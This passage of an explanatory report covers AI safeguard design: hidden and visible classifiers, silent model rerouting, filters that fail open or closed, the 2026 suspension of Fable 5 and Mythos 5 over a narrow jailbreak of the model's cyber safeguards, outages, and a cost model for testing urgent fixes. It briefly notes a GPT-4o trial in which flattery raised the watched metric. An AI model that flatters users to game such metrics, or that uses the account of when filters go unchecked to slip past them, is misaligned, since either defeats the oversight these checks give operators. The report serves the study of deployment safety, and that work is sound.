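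Anthropic's original reasoning makes sense because attackers who cannot tell when they have triggered a classifier learn less from each attempt, so the classifier may need less safety margin. But secrecy also deprives the operator of information, since users cannot report false positives they don't know about. If a bug had made the hidden safeguards apply to far more requests than Anthropic intended, the result would have looked like an unexplained decline in quality, and the faults in Claude Code that spring had taken weeks to trace. Hidden safeguards can also do more damage when they are wrong. A programmer who could have looked for help elsewhere after a refusal may instead build on a deliberately weakened answer.

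Anthropic told Fortune that making the safeguards visible might also lead to more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI faced similar complaints four months earlier. In February 2026 it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time turned on the safeguards it reserves for models with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. The company warned that while it was calibrating its classifiers, they might affect legitimate developers and security professionals.

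*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) explains that when the classifiers flagged a request, the system sent it to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. On February 12, a user who had noticed slower and different answers turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was producing the answers. The user posted the log in the discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). According to a message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI was still planning to add notices, and affected users could verify their identity to regain access. One person in the February discussion reported being rerouted again after verifying. By April, Codex displayed a notice.

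This differed from Anthropic's hidden safeguards because the logs recorded which model answered. But most people don't read those logs, so they would have known only that the tool had become worse.

OpenAI later adopted a different approach for some GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI, a request that triggers the classifiers now goes through another automated check, which can take time. If the model can answer safely, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to choose a faster, less capable model, but the system doesn't switch models without telling the user.

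A second check can remove many false positives. In the earlier example, the stricter classifier flagged 9,900 harmful requests and about five million harmless ones each day. Suppose a slower check then clears 90% of the harmless requests and keeps blocking 95% of the harmful ones. About 500,000 harmless requests are still blocked, half as many as before the tightening. But the second check also lets 495 harmful requests through, so the total missed rises from 100 to 595. The operator has to decide whether that increase is acceptable and pay for about five million extra checks a day.

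OpenAI also looks at patterns across an account. If an account sends many requests that seem risky, the extra check may temporarily apply to all its requests, including those unrelated to security or biology. Repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but weaker than they appear, because they can share a cause. For example, someone who maintains a login system may trigger the same false positive all day, and the tenth flag adds little evidence to the first.

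A restriction triggered by one user can also affect others. Many companies build products on OpenAI's API, so a single account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if suspicious traffic to its most cyber-capable models passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation. If the organisation labels each request with an identifier for its sender, OpenAI may be able to cut off only that person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one customer's behaviour, or a run of false positives, could take a product offline for everyone who uses it.

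### When the classifier itself is down

If a classifier stops working, the operator can let requests through unchecked (fail open), block them (fail closed) or send them to a weaker model. Several companies document what their filters do.

Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, Azure completes the request without it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in the part that reports the filter's results. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message; a program that ignores it will treat an unfiltered answer as if it had been filtered.

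Model Armor also fails open. Google Cloud skips the screening if the filter is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region handling the request, and warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or answers. Problems with permissions or quotas still produce an error when the filter is set to block. Google's Gemini service does not always fail open, since customers got errors when a different safety filter failed in the February 2026 incident.

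Some products that sit between a company's programs and an AI model do the opposite. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers one that checks requests with Amazon's Bedrock guardrails. If the check fails or takes longer than five seconds, the product rejects the request by default, although customers can choose to let traffic through. The AISIX gateway also blocks requests by default when Microsoft's safety service fails or times out, according to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. A company that uses Microsoft's filters in two places could therefore find that one lets traffic through during an outage while the other blocks it.

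The example service receives about 42 million requests an hour, about 417 of them harmful, and its classifier normally misses about four of those. If the classifier fails open for an hour, all 417 reach the model. Failing closed would stop them but also block nearly 42 million harmless requests, or about 100,000 for each harmful one. That ratio is worse than the 40,000 to one in the earlier example, so an operator could reasonably tighten a classifier and still choose to fail open when it breaks. The calculation assumes that the number of harmful requests stays the same, but it could rise sharply if attackers learned that the classifier was down.

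Sending every request to a weaker model would keep the service running and limit what an attacker could obtain. This would work only if the weaker model were safe to use without the broken classifier, and if any classifier of its own were still running. The weaker model would also need enough servers. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the service normally reroutes about one request in 200, so an outage would multiply the number of rerouted requests by about 200. If the operator had not reserved capacity for them, they could overload the weaker model too and cut off the people who normally use it.

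Whether a filter should fail open or closed depends on what it is for. Failing open may be reasonable for a filter that catches insults, especially if the model was also trained to avoid them. The operator can log unchecked conversations and scan them once the filter works again. Scanning them later is much less useful if the model has already helped someone attack a power station, or if it can act directly on other computers. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed action before it runs and to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

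## What is lost when a model is withdrawn from everyone at once?

Withdrawing a model blocks every request to it, including harmless ones. A classifier that fails closed has a similar effect, but a withdrawal is deliberate and can last for weeks. The clearest example so far is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

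At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees, from Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported at 12:25 the next morning that both models were off for everyone, so the withdrawal took about seven hours at most.

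The order covered only some users, but Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because it could not tell which users those were. A website can estimate a visitor's country from their network address, but nothing in a request shows citizenship. A French engineer in Chicago connects the same way as an American at the next desk. API requests are even harder to sort because they come from a customer's program, and Anthropic may know only which company is paying.

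The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a company could break the rules even if no foreign employee logged in to Claude, because an internal tool or automated agent might pass a foreign employee's request to the model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). That could count as a "deemed export", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked users to prove their citizenship. Without that time, it had to choose between shutting out Americans and risking a breach of export law.

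All other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed up. Customers therefore lost Anthropic's newest model but not the whole service.

The models came back in steps, starting on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API with a new classifier. Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Organisations that Anthropic and the government could identify got access five days before the public, which suggests that knowing who the users are can shorten a withdrawal as well as limit who it affects.

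### Did a narrow bypass justify a recall?

The government's letter did not explain its national security concern in any detail, so most public information about its reasons comes from Anthropic, the other party to the dispute. Officials were reacting to the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

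Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt essentially all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

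The government had some reason to act before it knew everything. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep the public from getting the same abilities through Fable 5, and the first flaw reported in them may not be the worst. Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence, and on June 12 officials could not have known the outcome.

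But Anthropic was already saying on June 12 that weaker models anyone can use could do the same thing, and officials could have tried to check this within hours. If it was true, withdrawing the strongest model would remove very little capability from attackers.

The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was weaker. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards only gave users what Glasswing partners already had, because the partners' version had fewer safeguards. The partners used the model to defend computer systems, so the order also harmed security. The order makes more sense as an export control, since it concerned who could use the technology and some partners were foreign. But American partners also lost access and didn't get it back for two weeks.

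Outside reactions were mostly critical. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. The government had already been in a dispute with the company for months, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition in its publicity.

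### What customers lost

There are few firm figures for the losses. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not estimate the losses it caused. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies with Fable 5 built into their software might face interruptions, especially if their systems automatically adopted the latest model, but it reported no actual losses.

The timing probably limited the damage. Fable 5 had been out for three days when it was withdrawn, so few customers are likely to have depended on it, and most could return to whatever they had used the week before. The order also came on a Friday evening in the United States, which gave American companies a weekend to adjust. Withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for a year would probably do much more damage.

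The cost depends on whether users have a replacement model, how long they take to switch, and how much less productive it makes them. For a rough estimate, suppose a company has 100 programmers whose time costs $100 an hour. Over the 12 working days of the suspension, they would work 9,600 hours, worth $960,000. If each programmer spends four hours switching to an older model, the company loses $40,000. If the older model then makes them 5% less productive, it loses another $48,000. If they have no replacement and a quarter of their work stops, the loss is $240,000.

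In this example, the switch itself costs almost as much as using a worse model for 12 days. A one-day withdrawal can therefore be expensive per hour if customers respond by changing their systems. Waiting might cost them less, but they can judge that only if the operator tells them how long the withdrawal is likely to last.

### Evidence from Italy and from earlier outages

Economists have better evidence from an earlier withdrawal. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until April 28. OpenAI could limit the block to Italy because the order applied to users according to their location, not their nationality.

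Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, in Italy and in other European countries. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect of the ban as

(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

The second bracket removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as a quiet week across Europe. The method assumes that without the ban, output in Italy would have moved in parallel with output elsewhere.

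Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around the ban rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The study concluded that people quickly got around the ban but lost working time doing so.

A 50% fall is hard to explain by the loss of ChatGPT alone. Total output could have halved only if ChatGPT's users normally produced at least half of it and all stopped work completely, and the product was just four months old. Two days is also a short time to measure work as irregular as programming. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same economists, examined over 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The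 two studies are better evidence that a sudden withdrawal disrupts work for a few days than that it reduces output by any particular amount.

Investors also seem to have expected a cost. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI returned about 9% less during the ban than those with less exposure. Share prices reflect expectations about years of future profits, and investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI after ChatGPT came back, so this figure doesn't measure the work lost in April 2023.

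Short outages are a cleaner experiment in one respect, because they happen repeatedly and nobody times them to suit the study. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found that trading in US shares declined while ChatGPT was down, particularly in companies that had just released news. Some investors were evidently using it to interpret that news within hours. The study is better evidence of dependence than of harm, because a drop in trading doesn't necessarily hurt anyone.

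All this evidence describes an early period. ChatGPT has far more users now, and programmers give agents whole tasks that they once did themselves with occasional advice from a chatbot, so losing access should be more disruptive. But there are more models to switch to than in early 2023, which should reduce the disruption.

Unlike Italy's ban, the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 was also impossible to get around, because Anthropic had stopped serving the model everywhere. Italians could reach ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country, since it was still running in the rest of the world. Fable 5 customers could only use a different model.

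### Can users simply switch?

A chat user can switch models in seconds, but a company that has built a product on one model may have tested only that model, and its instructions may not work as well with another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check whether internal policies, promises to customers, data-handling restrictions or industry rules required a review before they sent work to a substitute. It also told them to look for old model names and automatic fallbacks that might still point to the suspended models.

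Ordinary outages give companies a reason to prepare for losing a model. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the providers' own figures that ChatGPT was down for about 8 hours and claude.ai for about 13 over a 90-day period. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, or 456 hours, roughly 35 times claude.ai's downtime in that period. Waiting for service to return may be an adequate plan for most outages but useless for a withdrawal.

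User complaints suggest that disruption has become more common. The analytics company Ookla counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. Four major AI apps had a total of 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). ChatGPT had only two, although it produced some of the largest bursts of complaints. A service that normally attracts many complaints needs a larger burst to count, so these figures can't show that Claude was the least reliable of the four.

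A backup provider helps only if it is running and has spare capacity. Suppose one service handles 60% of all requests and two smaller ones handle 20% each. If both small services fail and half their traffic moves to the large one, its load rises by a third. If the large one fails and half its traffic is split equally between the small ones, the load on each rises by 75%. Many customers of a large provider may plan to fall back on a smaller one without knowing how many others plan to do the same.

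### September 3, 2026

On the morning of September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to coincide. The times in the table are in Pacific time and come mostly from the companies' status pages.

| Service | Trouble began | Main recovery | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
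| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | an "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | about 10:07 am | an outage at a Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | fix applied at 8:17 am | a routing error |

It is unclear when OpenAI's outage ended. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says the company marked it as resolved at 9:15 am, while Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* says 9:55 am. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second period of errors, which may explain the difference. According to OpenAI, some people who controlled Codex from a phone had to pair the device again afterwards.

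Some early reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth failure. Users complained of failed and slow responses, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in Google Cloud's service history.

Organisations that offered more than one model lost part of the benefit because the disruptions overlapped. Duke University's IT department reported problems with both Claude and OpenAI's services, and announced that Claude was working again while it was still waiting for OpenAI to recover (Duke OIT's *AI* (2026)).

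#### Coincidence

Separate failures sometimes overlap by chance, and the downtime figures give a rough idea of how often. ChatGPT was unavailable for about 0.36% of the time and claude.ai for about 0.6%. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for

0.0036 × 0.006 × 2,160 hours ≈ 0.047 hours,

or just under three minutes in 90 days. On September 3 they overlapped for at least 34 minutes, which is about as much as chance would produce in three years.

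The true figure is probably less extreme. Outages are more likely on weekday mornings in the United States, when engineers release changes and traffic is rising, so different providers' outages tend to coincide even when nothing else connects them. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had also failed on the same morning earlier, in June 2024, which Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) called unprecedented. Still, chance alone is a poor explanation for three overlapping failures if any of them are plausibly connected.

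#### Shared infrastructure

Claude and Grok share a supplier of computing power. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, apologised for an outage in Memphis to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners", but did not name the partners or say what had gone wrong (Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026)). Anthropic is one of its largest tenants and rents all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026)).

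Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's recorded outage, a gap small enough for one fault to have caused both. Claude's outage was only partial, as we would expect if Anthropic had lost one source of computing power but kept those from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

This explanation is less certain because Grok may no longer run at Colossus 1. Constantin reports that SpaceX rented out the site because it had trouble connecting it to its other data centres for work on Grok. If Grok now runs in other buildings, a single fault could have disrupted both Claude and Grok only by affecting something those buildings share with Colossus 1, such as power or a network link. Anthropic did not say which provider's infrastructure had failed, so a shared cause is likely but unconfirmed.

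The large cloud companies are less likely to have been the cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no outages that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally.

#### Users moving to ChatGPT

OpenAI's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's, and some people on X suggested that users switching from Claude and Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT. If so, this was also a correlated failure, but one caused by the extra traffic rather than by dependence on the same equipment, as when two services in one data centre fail together. One service's failure can overload another in this way even if they share nothing.

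The two kinds of failure need different safeguards. Moving to a different data centre would protect a provider from the first. It would need spare capacity, or a way to turn away some requests and keep serving the rest, to protect against the second.

The evidence that displaced users overloaded ChatGPT is weak. OpenAI blamed a routing error, not overload, and completed its first fix in only 34 minutes, while Claude and Grok were both still down. If displaced users had been the main cause, ChatGPT's problems should have continued until at least one of the others came back. ChatGPT is also the largest of the three, so a given number of extra users would affect it least. Codex might have been more exposed, because many programmers use it as an alternative to Claude Code. A rise in traffic could still have contributed, for instance by triggering the faulty routing. OpenAI's traffic data from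 the minutes before 7:43 am would show whether that happened.

Users saw the same errors in two other outages with very different causes. On July 23, 2026, failed network maintenance at an outside provider cut off OpenAI's traffic to and from one region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic denial-of-service protection caused a second wave of disruption, and the incident lasted nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026). In the other outage, OpenAI sent out a configuration update whose routing changes did not work with the version of an internal service then in use. A backup provider in a separate data centre would have helped customers in both cases.

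Customers cannot easily judge this in advance. Charlie Dai, a Forrester analyst quoted by ITPro, recommends using several models but adds that companies can't assess the risk properly while providers reveal so little about what they depend on. A customer who chose Claude and Grok as independent backups in September 2026 may have chosen two services that relied on the same infrastructure provider.

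### What the law requires

California's SB 1047 would have created the most explicit rule on emergency shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have applied to very large models, mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and describe in detail when it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and operation, along with any modified versions under the developer's control, but not copies that other people held.

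The bill would also have required developers to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk that stopping the model "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". They would have had to consider a hospital or power company that relied on the model, but probably not an ordinary business or a person using it for emotional support. The words "as appropriate" left developers a lot of discretion, and the bill set no threshold at which disruption should outweigh the danger of keeping the model running.

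SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models. A cluster operator is less able than a developer to consider the disruption this would cause, since it may not know what the models are doing or who uses them. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

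Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act requires a provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. For general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, "where necessary and appropriate".

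Neither article mentions the disruption that a withdrawal would cause. General EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a provider could argue that a recall would do more harm than a narrower measure. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent. That exception would probably apply in the cases where a sudden withdrawal is most disruptive.

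The US order of June 2026 relied on export controls, which Congress did not write with hosted AI models in mind. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of these powers against a particular advanced model. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the Commerce Department's controls, US policy is to use export controls only after full consideration of their impact on the country's economy, and only as far as necessary for certain aims. This general statement of policy is hard to enforce because the same law exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. It also concerns the economy as a whole, so it does not require officials to consider a particular group of users, let alone users abroad.

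None of these laws now in force expressly requires a developer or regulator to weigh the disruption to a model's users before withdrawing it. SB 1047 would have required this for critical infrastructure. A developer with revenue at stake could use such a duty as an excuse for delay. The bill reduced that risk by making disruption one factor to consider, which could not by itself prevent a shutdown.

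Before any of these events, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) described a range of responses to a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, based on how security teams handle cyberattacks. A developer can block particular users, limit how much anyone uses the model, remove a feature, prohibit certain uses, or take the whole model offline. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, have dedicated teams prepare these measures, and get business customers to agree to them in advance.

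The June order asked for one of the milder measures on that list, a restriction on certain users. Anthropic had to use the most severe one because before June 12 it had little reason to prepare to sort users by nationality. Checking every user's citizenship in case of such an order would have drawbacks, including a loss of privacy for people whom no order ever affects. Customers can prepare in less intrusive ways. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to list every tool that could call an advanced model and to record which substitute they use if it disappears. If customers in hospitals or utilities shared these lists with the developer, the developer would have a better idea of whom a shutdown would harm before it had to order one.

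## How long should an urgent change be tested before it goes everywhere?

An operator may not have to withdraw a model if it can make the model safer with a change such as a stricter filter or a new line in the system prompt. It can send the change to everyone at once or try it on a small group first. An instant release ends the harm sooner, but a test may catch a faulty change before it breaks the whole service. A simple mathematical model shows when each option does less harm overall.

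### A simple cost model

The model uses seven quantities:

- *h*: the harm per hour that the change would stop
- *p*: the chance that the change is faulty
- *C*: the cost per hour of a fault that reaches everyone
- *T*: the hours it takes to find and reverse such a fault
- *f*: the share of users in the test stage
- *d*: the length of the test stage in hours
- *s*: the chance that the test stage reveals a fault, if there is one

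With an instant release, the harm stops immediately and the only expected cost is that of a faulty change, *pCT*.

A staged release has three costs. The harm continues during the test for everyone outside the test group, which costs *hd*(1 − *f*). If the change is faulty, the test group suffers the fault, at an expected cost of *pfCd*. The test may also miss the fault, which then reaches everyone, at an expected cost of *p*(1 − *s*)*CT*. The total is

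*hd*(1 − *f*) + *pfCd* + *p*(1 − *s*)*CT*.

The two options cost the same when this total equals *pCT*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *s*)*CT* from both sides leaves *psCT* = *hd*(1 − *f*) + *pfCd*, and solving for *h* gives the break-even harm:

*h*\* = *pC*(*sT* − *fd*) / [*d*(1 − *f*)].

If the actual harm is below *h*\*, the test is worth its cost. If it is above, an instant release is cheaper.

Suppose a change has a 1% chance of being faulty, a fault that reached everyone would cost 100 units an hour, and engineers would need half an hour to find and reverse it. The test covers 1% of users for 15 minutes and reveals 90% of faults. Then

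*h*\* = 0.01 × 100 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.25) / (0.25 × 0.99) ≈ 1.8.

The 15-minute test is therefore worth running unless the continuing harm exceeds about 1.8% of the cost of a full outage. If a full outage costs $1 million an hour, the break-even harm is about $18,000 an hour. A jailbreak that leads to one $10 million incident every 1,000 hours, on average, does $10,000 of harm an hour, so the operator should test the fix first. If the jailbreak spreads and incidents become ten times as common, the harm rises to $100,000 an hour, and the operator should release the fix immediately.

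The next table gives the break-even harm, as a share of the cost of a full outage, for other values of *p* and *s*.

| | *s* = 90% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| *p* = 1% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.19% |
| *p* = 10% | 18% | 10% | 1.9% |

The break-even harm rises in proportion to *p*. Engineers are more likely to make mistakes when they write a fix in a hurry, so an urgent fix can need a test more than a routine one. A test that rarely detects faults is of little use, however risky the change. If *s* is below *fd*/*T*, or 0.5% in this example, the test causes more harm than it prevents, even when the change isn't urgent.

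Recovery time matters just as much. The break-even harm would rise to about 11% if engineers needed three hours, roughly the time Cloudflare took to make its main fix in November 2025, and fall to about 0.05% if they needed one minute. An operator that can undo a change quickly has less reason to test it. But *T* includes the time to find the fault, which took most of Cloudflare's three hours.

### Short tests and wide tests

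The 15 minutes in the example was arbitrary. A longer test reveals more faults, but each extra minute usually reveals fewer than the one before. Suppose that every 4.5 minutes of testing reveals half of the faults still hidden, so that 15 minutes reveals about 90%. The operator should stop when another minute of testing would cause more loss than it is expected to prevent. With the other figures unchanged, the best test length depends on the harm as follows.

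| Continuing harm, as a share of the cost of a full outage | Cheapest length of test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 24 minutes |
| 1% | about 10 minutes |
| 3% | about 3 minutes |
| above 4.6% | no test |

At a harm of 3%, a 15-minute test is worse overall than an instant release, but a three-minute test is better. An operator that doesn't have time for its usual test may still have time to test for a few minutes.

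The operator can also test on more people. Each user added to the test avoids the harm but risks a fault. Across all users, the harm costs *h* an hour and the risk costs *pC*, so widening the test saves money whenever *h* is greater than *pC*. In the example, *pC* is 1% of the cost of a full outage. If *h* is also 1%, a test on 10% of users costs the same as a test on 1% and gathers ten times as many requests. Urgent changes should therefore get short tests on many users, unless a fault would take time to appear.

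### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate and stops when engineers act. But if a model has already told someone how to make a weapon, a later fix cannot take the information back. An operator can include irreversible harm in *h* by multiplying its size by its probability, but the answer may then depend on a guess about the probability. A one-in-a-million chance each hour of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected harm of $1 million an hour, as much as the full outage in the example. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected harm is $10,000 an hour, which is below the break-even point. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell these two cases apart.

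A faulty fix can also do lasting damage. After CrowdStrike withdrew its update, some computers took more than ten days to recover, so *T* should include the full recovery time.

If a fix is faulty, the original harm continues until engineers write another fix. This happens whether a test or an outage reveals the fault, so it hardly affects the comparison. Temporarily blocking the most dangerous requests can affect the comparison a great deal, because it lowers *h* and lets the operator test the permanent fix for longer.

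Outages and misuse may also harm different people. An operator pays refunds and loses customers after an outage, while much of the harm from a misused model falls on third parties. An operator that counted only its own losses would underestimate *h* and test for too long.

### How many requests does a test need?

The chance that a test reveals a fault depends partly on how many requests it includes. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests, the chance that *n* requests all miss it is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to be 5%, so

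*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*.

A fault that affects 1% of requests takes about 300 requests to find, and one that affects 0.01% takes about 30,000. If a service with a billion requests a day tests a change on 1% of its users for 15 minutes, the test covers about 104,000 requests, enough to find a fault that affects one request in 35,000. The same test at a service with 100,000 requests a day covers only about ten requests, and can reliably find only faults that affect at least a quarter of requests. Small services therefore need to test on a larger share of their users or for longer.

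The calculation assumes that every request has the same independent chance of triggering the fault. If a fault affects only one region or one kind of customer, a million requests from other regions or customers will not reveal it. Cloudflare starts with its own employees and then customers on free plans, so these stages could miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

One occurrence of a fault is enough to detect it only if the fault is easy to recognise, as a crash usually is. A slight decline in the quality of answers has to be measured over many tasks. If a model completes 70% of programming tasks and a change reduces this to 67%, the operator would need to score about 3,800 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop half as large would take about four times as many tasks.

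Testing a change on more requests doesn't help if none of them trigger the fault, as with Google's quota check. Other faults appear too late for the test to catch, as at OpenAI in December 2024, when stored addresses hid the damage at first. Some faults even improve the metric the operator is watching, as flattery did in the GPT-4o trial.

The chance *s* is therefore the product of three separate chances: that something triggers the fault during the test, that the effect appears before the test ends, and that the operator measures it. If these are 30%, 80% and 90%, *s* is about 22%, and the break-even harm in the example falls from 1.8% to 0.4%.

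### When to install a security patch

System administrators have long faced a similar choice. If they install a security patch (a fix for a known flaw) immediately, it may break their systems, but if they wait, attackers may use the flaw. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, proposed a rule for balancing the two risks. As time passes, other people install the patch and report any problems, so a patch with no reported problems becomes less likely to be bad. Meanwhile more attackers learn about the flaw, and the chance of a break-in rises. Administrators should install the patch as soon as

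An urgent change has been tested long enough when the cost of installing it, plus the cost of recovering from a bad change multiplied by the chance that it is bad, is no more than the cost of recovering from a break-in multiplied by the chance of one.

To estimate how often patches are bad, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Patches existed for 112 of them, and software makers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18%. Shostack, a co-author, later gave the figure as about one in six, with most replacements coming within about 30 days. The median time before a public notice of the problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. New problems became noticeably rarer after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggested installing patches at one of those two points. With only 20 bad patches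 in the sample, the exact days may be due to chance.

An 18% chance of a fault is far higher than the 1% in the example above. If a 15-minute test caught 90% of faults, it would be worthwhile unless the continuing harm exceeded about a third of the harm from a full outage. If the test caught only 1% of faults, which is plausible for problems that took weeks to discover, that threshold would fall to 0.18%. The true figures are probably less extreme, because some of the revisions may have been minor and an operator watching its own servers could notice a problem long before the software maker announced it.

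Waiting also works only if others try the change first. Beattie and colleagues joked that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. A company that runs its own AI service usually has nobody else to try a change for it, so it has to use a staged rollout, in which some of its users get the change before the rest.

The study did not consider switching off the vulnerable service, arguing that anyone who can manage without it probably should not be running it at all, or should run it where a break-in would do little harm. That argument is hard to accept for AI models, because Anthropic's customers managed without Fable 5 for 19 days and the model was still useful enough to bring back.

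The 10-day and 30-day waits now look dangerously long for software that faces the internet. Attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, and in November 2026 Google reported that hackers were using AI to do this (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The chance of a break-in may therefore jump as soon as a patch comes out. Attackers learn less from a change to a hosted model, because they can see only how its answers change.

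Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later developed an economic model of patch timing in large organisations that weighs confidentiality against availability. The distinction is useful because repairing a system ends an outage but doesn't undo the theft of information.

### Staged releases at LinkedIn

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, studied the balance between speed and risk at LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. An experiment typically went through four stages of about six days each before reaching everyone. Staff ran stages that reached 5% of users for almost as long as those that reached 50%, although the smaller stages are mainly useful for catching serious damage and the larger ones for measuring the effect precisely.

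Xu and colleagues found that testing a change on a small share of users can do more damage than testing it on a large share. In their example, two days on 50% of users would be enough to detect a change that reduces LinkedIn's revenue by 1%, but two weeks on 10% would not. The smaller test would also lose more money, because it is equivalent to exposing every user for 1.4 days rather than one.

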